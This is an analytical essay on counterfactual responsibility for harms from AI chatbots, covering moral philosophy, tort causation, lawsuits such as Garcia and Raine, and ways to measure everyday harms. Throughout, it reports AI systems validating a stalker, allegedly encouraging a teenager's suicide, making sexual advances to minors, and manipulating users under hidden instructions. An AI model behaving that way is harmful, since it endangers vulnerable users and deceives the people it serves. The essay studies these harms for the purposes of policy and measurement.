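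Even if he quoted ChatGPT accurately, much depends on what he had typed. The quoted replies don't include any instruction to follow or threaten anyone. Many friends would advise a single man who likes fitness to look for a partner at a gym. But that advice would be reckless if he had just explained that several gyms had banned him and that a woman had a court order against him. The full conversations would show whether he had told ChatGPT this.

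Another possible cause is mania, which could explain both the stalking and Dadig's long conversations with a chatbot about his destiny. Nestoryak (2025), the FBI agent who investigated the case, notes in *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* that Dadig had claimed on social media that he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, in a severe manic episode with psychotic features. Dadig's lawyer told Ward that his client's mental health had seemed to change about six months earlier, which would be around the time the stalking began. The affidavit, which set out the first three charges, does not mention ChatGPT.

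The timing does not resolve the question either. Nestoryak describes harassment starting in June 2025, and the prosecutors date the crimes from May. (Court Watch places the first gym bans in the summer of 2024, but this looks like a mistake for 2025.) If he began talking to ChatGPT only after he had started to stalk women, the conversations cannot have given him the idea. They could still have encouraged him to continue, by making the bans and complaints look like signs of success.

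Dadig might therefore have stalked women without ChatGPT, but fewer of them or for less time. Suppose there was a 30% chance that, without its encouragement, he would have stopped after five victims instead of 11. ChatGPT would then have added 1.8 victims on average (30% of six), even though he would most likely have stalked all 11 anyway. The 30% is invented, and the case gives no way to estimate the real probability.

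It is equally unclear what Dadig would have turned to without ChatGPT. A real therapist would probably have been alarmed by what he was saying. An online forum for men who resent women might have encouraged him more than any chatbot would. He also had his podcast, where even hostile attention seemed to please him.

The case does show that somebody can take a chatbot's replies as approval while he is committing serious crimes. Court Watch cites a calculation by Wired, based on OpenAI's estimates, that about 560,000 people a week may send ChatGPT messages that indicate mania or psychosis. If encouragement led one in 10,000 of them to harass somebody they would otherwise have left alone, there would be 56 new harassers. An investigator looking at any one of them would face the same uncertainty as in Dadig's case. Detecting the effect would require comparing large groups of users, such as those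 who talked to a more and a less agreeable version of the same model.

### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not meet the framework's five criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that harder to defend on two of the criteria. Persuasion is evidently measurable, and it may also be net new, since nobody in 2021 could buy conversations more persuasive than those of champion debaters, at any scale.

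OpenAI can still point to the severity criterion, because no experiment has come close to showing that a persuasive model could cause thousands of deaths. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, people who worry about persuasion have mostly warned about subtler harms, such as that elections and fundraising drives might go to whoever has the best AI. A threshold set in deaths and billions of dollars is poorly suited to measuring such harms.

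Google made the opposite decision five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google tests for this partly with Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, which it used on Gemini 3 Pro.

Like OpenAI's criteria, Google's threshold requires the harm to be "additional", which means it needs a baseline, and to reach a "severe scale". Google's threshold is also limited to models that are "misused", so it covers a fraudster who sets up a chatbot to talk pensioners out of their savings, but not a chatbot that tells angry people they are right without anyone misusing it. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of capability levels in some areas to help it notice less extreme risks sooner.

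The European Union's AI Act is broader because its ban on manipulative techniques applies to everyday products and is not limited to catastrophes. But the harm must be significant, and the Act leaves open what people would "otherwise" have decided, as Tappin pointed out.

Akbulut and colleagues' results show how much depends on what "otherwise" means. Suppose a regulator wanted to know how many people changed sides because Gemini manipulated them. If "otherwise" means reading one-sided material, the answer is 30 in every 100 in the finance task (65 minus 35) and nine in the health task. If it means talking to the same AI without the instructions to manipulate, the answer is three in the finance task, which could be chance, and 14 in the health task. Manipulation therefore appears to be a bigger problem in finance under the first comparison, but in health under the second.

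The second comparison seems closer to the purpose of the ban, because the Act prohibits manipulative techniques, not persuasive chatbots in general. But it would excuse most of the AI's influence in the finance task, where Gemini changed nearly as many minds when it had only a hidden goal. On this reading, a company could comply with the Act by having its chatbot argue honestly for whatever the company wants to sell. The comparison also doesn't work for a chatbot that merely agrees with its users, since there is no manipulative technique to remove.

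## Whether "it would have happened anyway" removes responsibility

If the first four premises of the availability argument are true, the harm would have happened without the AI and would have been just as bad, so the added harm under the formula is zero. The conclusion that nobody did wrong by supplying the AI still requires the fifth premise, that only the difference the AI makes matters.

In a simple case that tests that premise, an adult shows pornography to a twelve-year-old who would otherwise have come across the same video a week later, with the same effect. Because the child has now seen it, they won't watch it next week. If they did, the adult would have added an exposure. By the end of next week, the child is no worse off than if the adult had done nothing. Nearly everyone would still think the adult had done something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about why.

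### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses people who take a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it if they refused. He thinks there is something shabby about this excuse but finds it hard to say what is wrong with it.

Part of Glover's answer concerns differences too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now claim that nobody will miss one bean. Glover replies that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

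That reply doesn't work against the weapons chemist, whose replacement would do the whole job. Glover looked instead for side effects, such as the encouragement that one scientist's acceptance gives to others. He was suspicious of people who refuse even when refusing helps nobody, because they may care more about staying blameless than about the victims.

Bernard Williams had used a similar example to argue the other way in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist, has a family to support and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept. Williams thought they were wrong, because each of us has a special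 responsibility for what we do, beyond our responsibility for what others do. He did not think this always decides the matter. In his other example, a man can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one, and Williams thought the utilitarians were probably right that he should.

George is in a similar position to a company whose chatbot replaces something worse, since in both cases refusing would leave other people worse off. The adult in the example has a much weaker excuse than George, because showing the child the video doesn't spare the child any harm.

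### Two assassins

In cases of pre-emption, one cause produces a result and so stops another from producing it. In the usual example, an assassin shoots a politician dead. Another assassin, who would have killed him a second later, sees him fall and lowers the rifle.

On a common definition, to harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The first assassin shortened the politician's life by only one second, and the second did not shorten it at all. The definition therefore implies that neither of them seriously harmed him, even though he was killed.

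One response is to drop the comparison and say that people do harm whenever they cause something bad, such as pain or death. On this view the first assassin does harm, but so does a surgeon who makes an incision, even if the operation saves the patient's life. Another response is to keep the comparison but explain the wrong by something other than harm, such as the assassin's intention or the politician's right not to be killed. The assassin may then have left the politician no worse off and still have wronged him.

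Derek Parfit offers a third response in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, one person tricks a man into drinking poison, and a second person kills him before it takes effect. If either had held back, the man would still have died. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference. He identifies the people who together cause the harm as the smallest group that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently.

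Parfit's principle fits competing companies well. The owners of pornography sites without age checks, for example, could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others. The principle fits the adult less well. If an older pupil was going to show the child the video next week, the adult and the pupil might form the kind of group the principle covers, though the pupil hasn't done anything yet. But if the child would have found the video by accident, there is no second person, and the principle gives no reason to condemn the adult.

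### The case for counting only differences

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends judging acts by their consequences. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers a new crate. Customers cannot tell whether they are the one, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, which averages out to one chicken each. Kagan concludes that people should act on the difference they can expect to make, even if they will probably make none.

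The adult cannot be certain what the child will see next week. If the child has a 90% chance of seeing the material anyway, the adult has taken, for no good reason, a 10% risk of exposing a child who would otherwise not have seen it. Someone who cares only about consequences can condemn that without a special principle against personally taking part in wrongdoing.

Julia Nefsky objects, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), that some harms have no trigger. Parfit describes a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. There may be no single press that takes a victim from one level of suffering to a worse one, in which case nobody has even a small chance of making the press that matters. Nefsky adds that even where a trigger exists, people may have good reason to think the total is far from it. For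 example, a customer who knows that the butcher always throws away several unsold chickens can expect buying one to make a difference of much less than one chicken.

Her second point applies to the availability argument. The better a company's evidence that its users would go elsewhere, the less difference it can expect a refusal to make. If the evidence were perfect, Kagan's argument would give the company no reason to refuse.

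Consequentialists can also reply that refusing can harm people. If George turns the job down and his zealous replacement develops a deadlier weapon, George's integrity doesn't help the people it kills. They can add that blame and punishment have consequences too. If a society excused killers whenever a second killer was ready, killers would soon work in pairs to avoid punishment. A consequentialist can therefore agree that the first assassin made almost no difference and still want him in prison. This version of the view is hard to dismiss because it leads to the ordinary verdict on the adult, only for a different reason.

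| View | What was wrong with showing the child the video | What could excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actual difference matters | Almost nothing, since the child saw it a week early | No excuse needed |
| The expected difference matters (Kagan) | The child might never have seen it | Near certainty that the child would have |
| People can do harm together (Parfit) | The adult was one of several people who together made sure of the harm | Nobody else was going to show the child |
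| People are specially responsible for their own acts (Williams) | The adult did it | Preventing something much worse |

Only the first view lets the adult off completely, and it is the one that the availability argument needs.

### When the adult is a company

Suppose a company's chatbot shows something explicit to 20,000 twelve-year-olds, and the company has excellent evidence that 98% of them would have seen the same thing within a week anyway. An adult who said that one particular child would have seen it anyway would very probably be right, but a company that says so of all 20,000 is almost certainly wrong about some of them. By its own figures, it has exposed 400 children who would not otherwise have seen the material that week. With this many children, the actual number would be close to the expected one.

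Nefsky's objection also matters less here. The torturers' victims suffer from the combined effect of all the presses, but each of the 400 children is harmed separately, so the company's conduct doesn't have to reach any threshold to matter.

A company also has far more influence than one adult over what would have happened anyway. When a large service allows something, smaller services can argue that their users would otherwise have gone there. Krueger similarly feared that careless laboratories could excuse one another.

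Because of its size, the company also has more to weigh against a restriction. A clumsy one could take something useful from all 980,000 of its other users, whereas the adult gives up nothing worthwhile by leaving the child alone.

### How courts decide what caused a harm

Courts ordinarily begin with the but-for test, under which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test has the same problem when another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1920, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire from a railway engine apparently merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither was a but-for cause. The court allowed the railway to be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

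California juries also decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, meaning a factor that is more than remote or trivial. Under the standard instruction for most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The but-for test therefore usually still applies, except where two independent causes were each enough to cause the harm.

Richard Wright proposed a more precise test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually occurred and was sufficient for the result. The first assassin's shot was a cause of the politician's death because the other conditions in the set would not have been sufficient without it. The second assassin never fired, so there was no second shot to count as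 a cause. By the same reasoning, the adult caused the child to see the video, and next week's exposure was not a cause because it never took place.

Even when a court finds that a defendant caused a death, it can consider what would have happened otherwise when setting damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and died of the shock. The New Hampshire court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company had shortened his life very little, and the damages should reflect that.

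Some duties to children don't depend on what anyone else would have done. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy. The sale itself was the offence, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the boy couldn't have bought the magazines in another shop, or that the magazines had hurt him.

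Compensation usually does require proof of cause, and the standard of proof suits single accidents better than products with millions of users. A plaintiff in a civil case must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If 40 in every 100,000 vulnerable users would be seriously harmed without a chatbot, and 60 are with it, the chatbot is responsible for 20 of the 60. But if nothing distinguishes those 20 from the rest, each plaintiff has only a one in three chance of being among them, and all 60 could lose. If 100 were harmed with the chatbot instead of 60, each plaintiff's chance would be 60%, and all 100 could win, including the 40 who would have been harmed anyway. Conversation records may provide better evidence than these odds by showing what the chatbot contributed in a particular case, which is one reason the parties in recent lawsuits have fought over them.

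### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he had become dependent on the app and had romantic and sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough if proved. The court did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

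The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law normally imposes that duty only on those with custody or control of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. But the court found a duty under another rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others, and who can control that risk, to lessen it or take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app. This duty doesn't depend on whether a teenager could have found a similar character on another app.

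Causation came up mainly in the claim that the company had failed to warn. A missing warning causes harm only if a warning would have changed what happened. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who didn't read the warning on a product, or who already knew the risk, cannot blame the injury on a failure to warn. The defendants objected that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings. The court did not require that, and accepted her allegation that she would have kept him off the app and sought more help if she had known the dangers.

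*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, criticised the ruling as extremely dangerous for the AI industry. Goldman asked whether Garcia had used the service, since otherwise she might never have seen a warning. This is a good objection, because a warning shown only to a 14-year-old in love with a character might have changed nothing. But the company could have warned parents directly.

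The court also relied on a counterfactual when it let Garcia treat the app as a defective product. It reasoned that what the characters wrote may have hurt her son, but that those conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which included a failure to confirm users' ages. Goldman thinks this distinction between an app's design and its content makes no sense, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

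Another claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer the person has reason to believe is under 16. Breaking a law designed to protect a particular group can itself count as negligence. The court let this claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the written conversations amounted to simulated sex.

Much of the evidence about cause would have been difficult for both sides. A therapist who didn't know about the chatbot had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A defence lawyer could have used this to suggest another cause, and Garcia's lawyers could have replied that the therapist lacked the most important fact. No jury heard either argument, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*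 (2026). The court dismissed the case, allowing 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April, and there is no sign that anyone reopened the case.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

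OpenAI replied that November that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described reaching out to others in his last weeks. OpenAI made a version of the availability argument in the same filing, stating that he had obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and a website.

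That last point might answer the allegation about information, if the other sources gave him the same details. It does little to answer the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him and came between him and his family, because a web page does not reply to a teenager or advise him against talking to his mother. Someone assessing substitution would have to ask what, if anything, would have replaced those conversations.

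His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him more susceptible to encouragement. The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards sometimes worked, though they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a user in danger and the conversations continued.

OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that it blamed the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported for Bloomberg. This part of the dispute is about blame, since whether Raine broke the terms has no bearing on whether he would have died without the chatbot.

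The two sides also disagree about how much of the record the public should see. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

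#### Rulings in 2026

The lawsuit is unresolved, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused the death. On 3 February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

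In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg did not think the suit overlapped enough with the state cases to justify waiting for them. The ruling was procedural and did not decide what part ChatGPT had played.

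OpenAI has made a different argument in a Florida case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. That defence concerns foresight and duty, so it could succeed even if his conversations with ChatGPT did make a difference.

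*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. More courts will probably face the issue soon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week in October.

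### One factor among eight

Anthropic takes a middle position in Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues list eight things that affect how much weight a possible harm should get:

1. how probable the harm is
2. the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions, for example when a request involves freely available information
3. how severe the harm is, and whether it is reversible
4. how many people it affects
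5. whether Claude is the proximate cause, as opposed to helping a person who then does the harm
6. whether anyone consented, as when only the user is at risk
7. how responsible Claude is, for example if somebody deceived it
8. how vulnerable the people involved are

In the case of the adult and the child, the second factor indicates very little harm if the child would have seen the video anyway. That excuse is relevant, but the other factors on the list easily outweigh it. The adult is the proximate cause and was not deceived, and a twelve-year-old is vulnerable and cannot give meaningful consent.

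Askell and colleagues illustrate the limits of this excuse with a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. They imagine 1,000 people sending it. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find and useful to know. Claude can explain what not to mix because doing so gives the few with bad intentions little help. But Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. Even if the instructions are available elsewhere, for Claude to provide them without hesitation "isn't in line with its character".

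Glover might have objected that concern for Claude's character protects Claude, not the people who breathe the gas. Another passage of the constitution suggests a better reason, which is that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. A model that learns to give dangerous instructions whenever they are available elsewhere may become less careful with instructions that are not. If so, the habit of giving such answers could make a large difference even when a single answer makes none.

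The 1,000 users also show why Claude's answers shouldn't be assessed one at a time. So many people send Claude similar messages that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would let them do little harm.

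Under the constitution, there are a few things Claude must never do, including creating child sexual abuse material, whatever the counterfactual impact or the argument for doing them. These rules restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, which is close to Williams's idea of special responsibility. Askell and colleagues admit that this has unattractive results in rare cases, but accept them for the sake of predictability.

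The constitution gives the eight factors no numerical weights, so two careful readers could still disagree about a close case. It also treats refusal as having downsides, which prevents the other seven factors from being used to justify refusing everything.

### Permission, blame and effort

Much of the disagreement about the fifth premise comes from using the same answer to decide what to permit, whom to blame and where to spend effort on safety.

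Someone deciding what to permit should compare rules, because a permission applies to everyone who can use it. If a rule let adults show children pornography whenever the children would soon see it anyway, more adults would do so, and each could cite the others as evidence that the condition was met. The comparison should also include benefits, so a rule that lets chatbots answer teenagers' questions about sex may be justified even if a few answers do harm.

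Blame depends more on what people knew, intended and could control than on how much difference they made. Each of two assassins can deserve as much blame as a lone assassin would, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. A company that knowingly lets its chatbot make sexual advances to children is no less to blame because a competitor does the same. A developer can also make a large difference and deserve little blame, as when it tests a model carefully and the model still does harm that nobody could have foreseen.

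The claim that a harm would have happened anyway is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose a safety team has time for one of two projects. The first would stop a chatbot from writing explicit stories for teenagers who ask, which happens 10,000 times a year, but in 95% of cases the teenager would find something equally harmful elsewhere. The second would stop it from making sexual advances to teenagers who didn't ask, which happens 2,000 times a year. If each episode does the same harm, the first project prevents the harm of 500 episodes and the second prevents the harm of 2,000. The team should start with the second, even though the first concerns five times as many conversations. The explicit stories would still be unacceptable, and the company would still be answerable for those the chatbot writes in the meantime.

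## How everyday harms could be measured

A safety team that wants to choose between projects by how much harm each would prevent needs to know how many harmful episodes there are, how bad they are and how many would have happened anyway. Hardly anybody has these numbers for everyday harms, but four kinds of evidence could supply some of them.

| Evidence | Episodes (q) | Share that would have happened anyway (s) | Harm with the AI (hA) | Harm of the alternative (hB) |
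|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model's replies | How often it breaks a rule on chosen prompts | – | – | – |
| Incident records | A minimum | – | What some serious cases were like | – |
| Surveys, diaries and tracking of what chatbots replace | How often people use them | An estimate | – | What the alternatives are |
| Experiments that change access or a feature | How many the change prevents | An estimate, if researchers also track other services | Only combined with hB | Only combined with hA |

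AI companies mostly publish the first kind, which reveals the least about what would have happened otherwise.

### Tests of a model's replies

In October 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model that was meant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the August version on the same sets of difficult conversations. Another language model checked each reply against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that did not break them. Two of the tests were new, one covering unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the other covering users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

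| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |

OpenAI built the tests behind the August figures around cases that its models handled badly, so the figures do not mean that ChatGPT failed half of its ordinary users. A companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also estimates the change in real conversations and reports how clinicians rated the new model against the older GPT-4o. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 95% in the test, by about 80% in real conversations and by 42% in the clinicians' ratings. For mental health, the figures are 90%, 65% and 39%. The clinicians' figures use a different baseline, but even the other two differ enough to make a test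 score a poor guide to ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so it is not always clear which replies should count as failures.

The post comes closer to measuring q when it estimates that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 per million, show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. These users have not necessarily been harmed.

OpenAI added both new tests to its standard pre-release checks with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Its more recent system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes separate tests of replies to users under 18 and mental health tests with simulated users. Simulated users suit a problem like dependence better than single prompts do, because dependence develops over many messages. Anthropic also compares its models with their predecessors, and reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies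 to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

All of these tests check replies against a rule, and the only alternative they compare a chatbot with is another model. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely man that he needs nobody else. The reply fails the test whether he would otherwise have phoned his brother or gambled online. This is a sensible way for a developer to find faults it can fix, but it cannot show whether using the chatbot leaves anyone better or worse off.

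Outside testers face the same limit. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. It called the launch a "natural experiment". ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play. But after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted, and parents got no alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts. These faults are serious, but the testers were not teenagers in distress, so the experiment could measure how the launch changed ChatGPT's replies and alerts but not how it affected teenagers.

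### When a harmless reply is the problem

A reply can also fail a child without breaking any rule. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a child who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She mentions in passing that her arm is sore after the previous evening and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. The chatbot responds only to the homework question.

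Egal and Taskin examined 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of harm categories that developers use to build filters and tests. Of the 174 categories, 144 had definitions clear enough to classify. Of those, 104 describe what a model writes, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reveals that someone else is hurting them. Many of the lists include child abuse, but as something the model must not depict or assist.

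The researchers then sent six consumer chatbots five invented messages written as if by children. When a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognised the harm. They did much worse when a child mentioned their own situation in passing. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Thirty replies are a small sample, and the same chatbots might do better on another day. The evidence on the taxonomies is firmer, although the paper's title slightly overstates it, since 25 of the categories concern what the user is trying to do.

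How much such a reply harms the child depends on what she would have done without the chatbot. The chatbot may have deprived her of a chance of rescue if she would have told a teacher, but it left her situation unchanged if she would have told nobody. The chatbot would get full marks in both cases on a test that scores only its replies.

### What incident records add

Researchers can also start from harm that has already been reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,331 incidents that involved both AI and a person under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest came from two smaller public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded each case for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure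 that most directly led to the incident, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Most direct failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Errors by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

About a third of the incidents involved sexualised depictions or sexual exploitation of children. Another 409 involved psychological harm, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

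Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. This is plausible given one of their cases, in which students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a nudification app on photos of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so a test of how it treated its users would have missed the harm to them. But the researchers inferred the gap between benchmarks and harm from the failures they had coded, without comparing any product's test scores with its incidents. Their two coders also agreed less on failures (0.67) than on harms (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore call their findings on failures provisional.

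Some of the coding also favours their conclusion. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and they count this as a failure of deployment, not of the model. A tester with such an account could have found the problem before release. So developers may need more realistic tests as well as protections beyond the model.

The records cannot give an incident rate for chatbots, because they also cover video recommendations, robotaxis and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place for each incident. Newspapers are also more likely to report a dramatic event than a dependence that grows over months. Jiao and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting that includes standard details, such as the child's age band and whether the child used the system or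 only appeared in its output. Investigators could also record whether the child had been looking for the material and had found it elsewhere before, which would give a first indication of s.

### Finding out what chatbots replace

Tappin suggests estimating substitution with methods researchers have used to study what social media replaces. The simplest is to ask people what they would have done without the chatbot, but they often guess wrong. Diaries, and short questionnaires sent to people's phones during the day, depend less on memory. Researchers can use them to compare evenings when someone talked to a chatbot with evenings when they did not, though the comparison could mislead because people may turn to the chatbot on their worst evenings. Tracking software records which apps people open but misses what they do offline, such as visiting a friend.

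Deactivation experiments avoid most of these problems. Researchers ask a random half of a group to give up a service for a few weeks and observe how they spend the time instead. Suppose that people who give up a companion chatbot free up 60 minutes a day, and spend 25 of them watching videos, 10 using another chatbot, 5 with other people and 20 sleeping. A fair baseline would combine these alternatives in the same proportions.

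They are shares of time, though, while s is a share of harmful episodes. Someone who replaces an hour of chatbot conversation with an hour of videos may replace none of the unwanted sexual messages. People who volunteer to give up a chatbot are also probably less attached to it than those who refuse.

### Switching off one feature

Giving up a chatbot removes the helpful conversations along with the harmful ones, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular feature does harm could switch off only that feature for a random group of accounts. This is technically feasible. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company already places accounts in the teenage version according to the user's stated or estimated age.

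Researchers could study unprompted messages, such as a companion chatbot's notification that it misses a user who has not opened the app. They could also study romantic personas for adults.

1. Independent researchers recruit adult users, tell them that some features may change, and measure their loneliness, sleep and distress.
2. The company switches off unprompted messages for a random half of them for three months. The other half keep the app as it is.
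3. The researchers check the app's records to confirm that the messages stopped and to see how much less people used it.
4. With permission, they track participants' other apps and websites, and ask several times a week about time spent offline.
5. They count harmful episodes, which they have defined in advance, wherever these occur. An unwanted sexual message counts whether it comes from this chatbot, a competitor's or a person.
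6. They compare the two groups as originally assigned, including people who left for another chatbot. Excluding those people would hide the substitution that the study is meant to detect.

The group without the feature does whatever it would ordinarily do. Nobody in this study is given a task, as in uplift studies, or a set of cards to read, as in Google DeepMind's persuasion experiments. Suppose the researchers found the following numbers of harmful episodes per 1,000 people.

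| Where the episode happened | Messages on | Messages off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With this chatbot | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Anywhere else | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Total | 300 | 270 | −30 |

Switching off the messages prevented 60 episodes with the chatbot, but 30 others happened elsewhere instead, so s is 0.5. The company would see only the drop of 60 in its own records. If the episodes elsewhere were twice as harmful, the change would not have reduced total harm, since 60 × 1 equals 30 × 2. The measures of distress and loneliness would help reveal this, and would also show whether people missed the messages.

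The study would need many participants. Suppose that 2% of people with the feature suffer serious distress, and switching it off reduces this to 1.6%. Researchers would need about 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the outcome were a hundred times rarer, they would need about 1.8 million per group. A large company could recruit the smaller number, but nobody is likely to persuade millions of people to let researchers track their phones. Such experiments can measure common harms, like lost sleep, much better than rare ones, like suicide.

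The result would also apply to one company acting alone, and s would probably be lower if a law applied to every company. To study a law, researchers could compare places where it takes effect on different dates, as they did with age checks for pornography. A company that has decided to remove a feature could remove it from groups of accounts in random order, then compare the accounts that lost it early with those that lost it later.

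### Experiments with minors

Researchers may not expose children to something they expect to be harmful, because the children would bear a new risk so that other people could learn from it, and they are too young to consent. An experiment that removes a feature adds no such risk, because the children who lose the feature face less of the suspected harm and the others keep what they already had.

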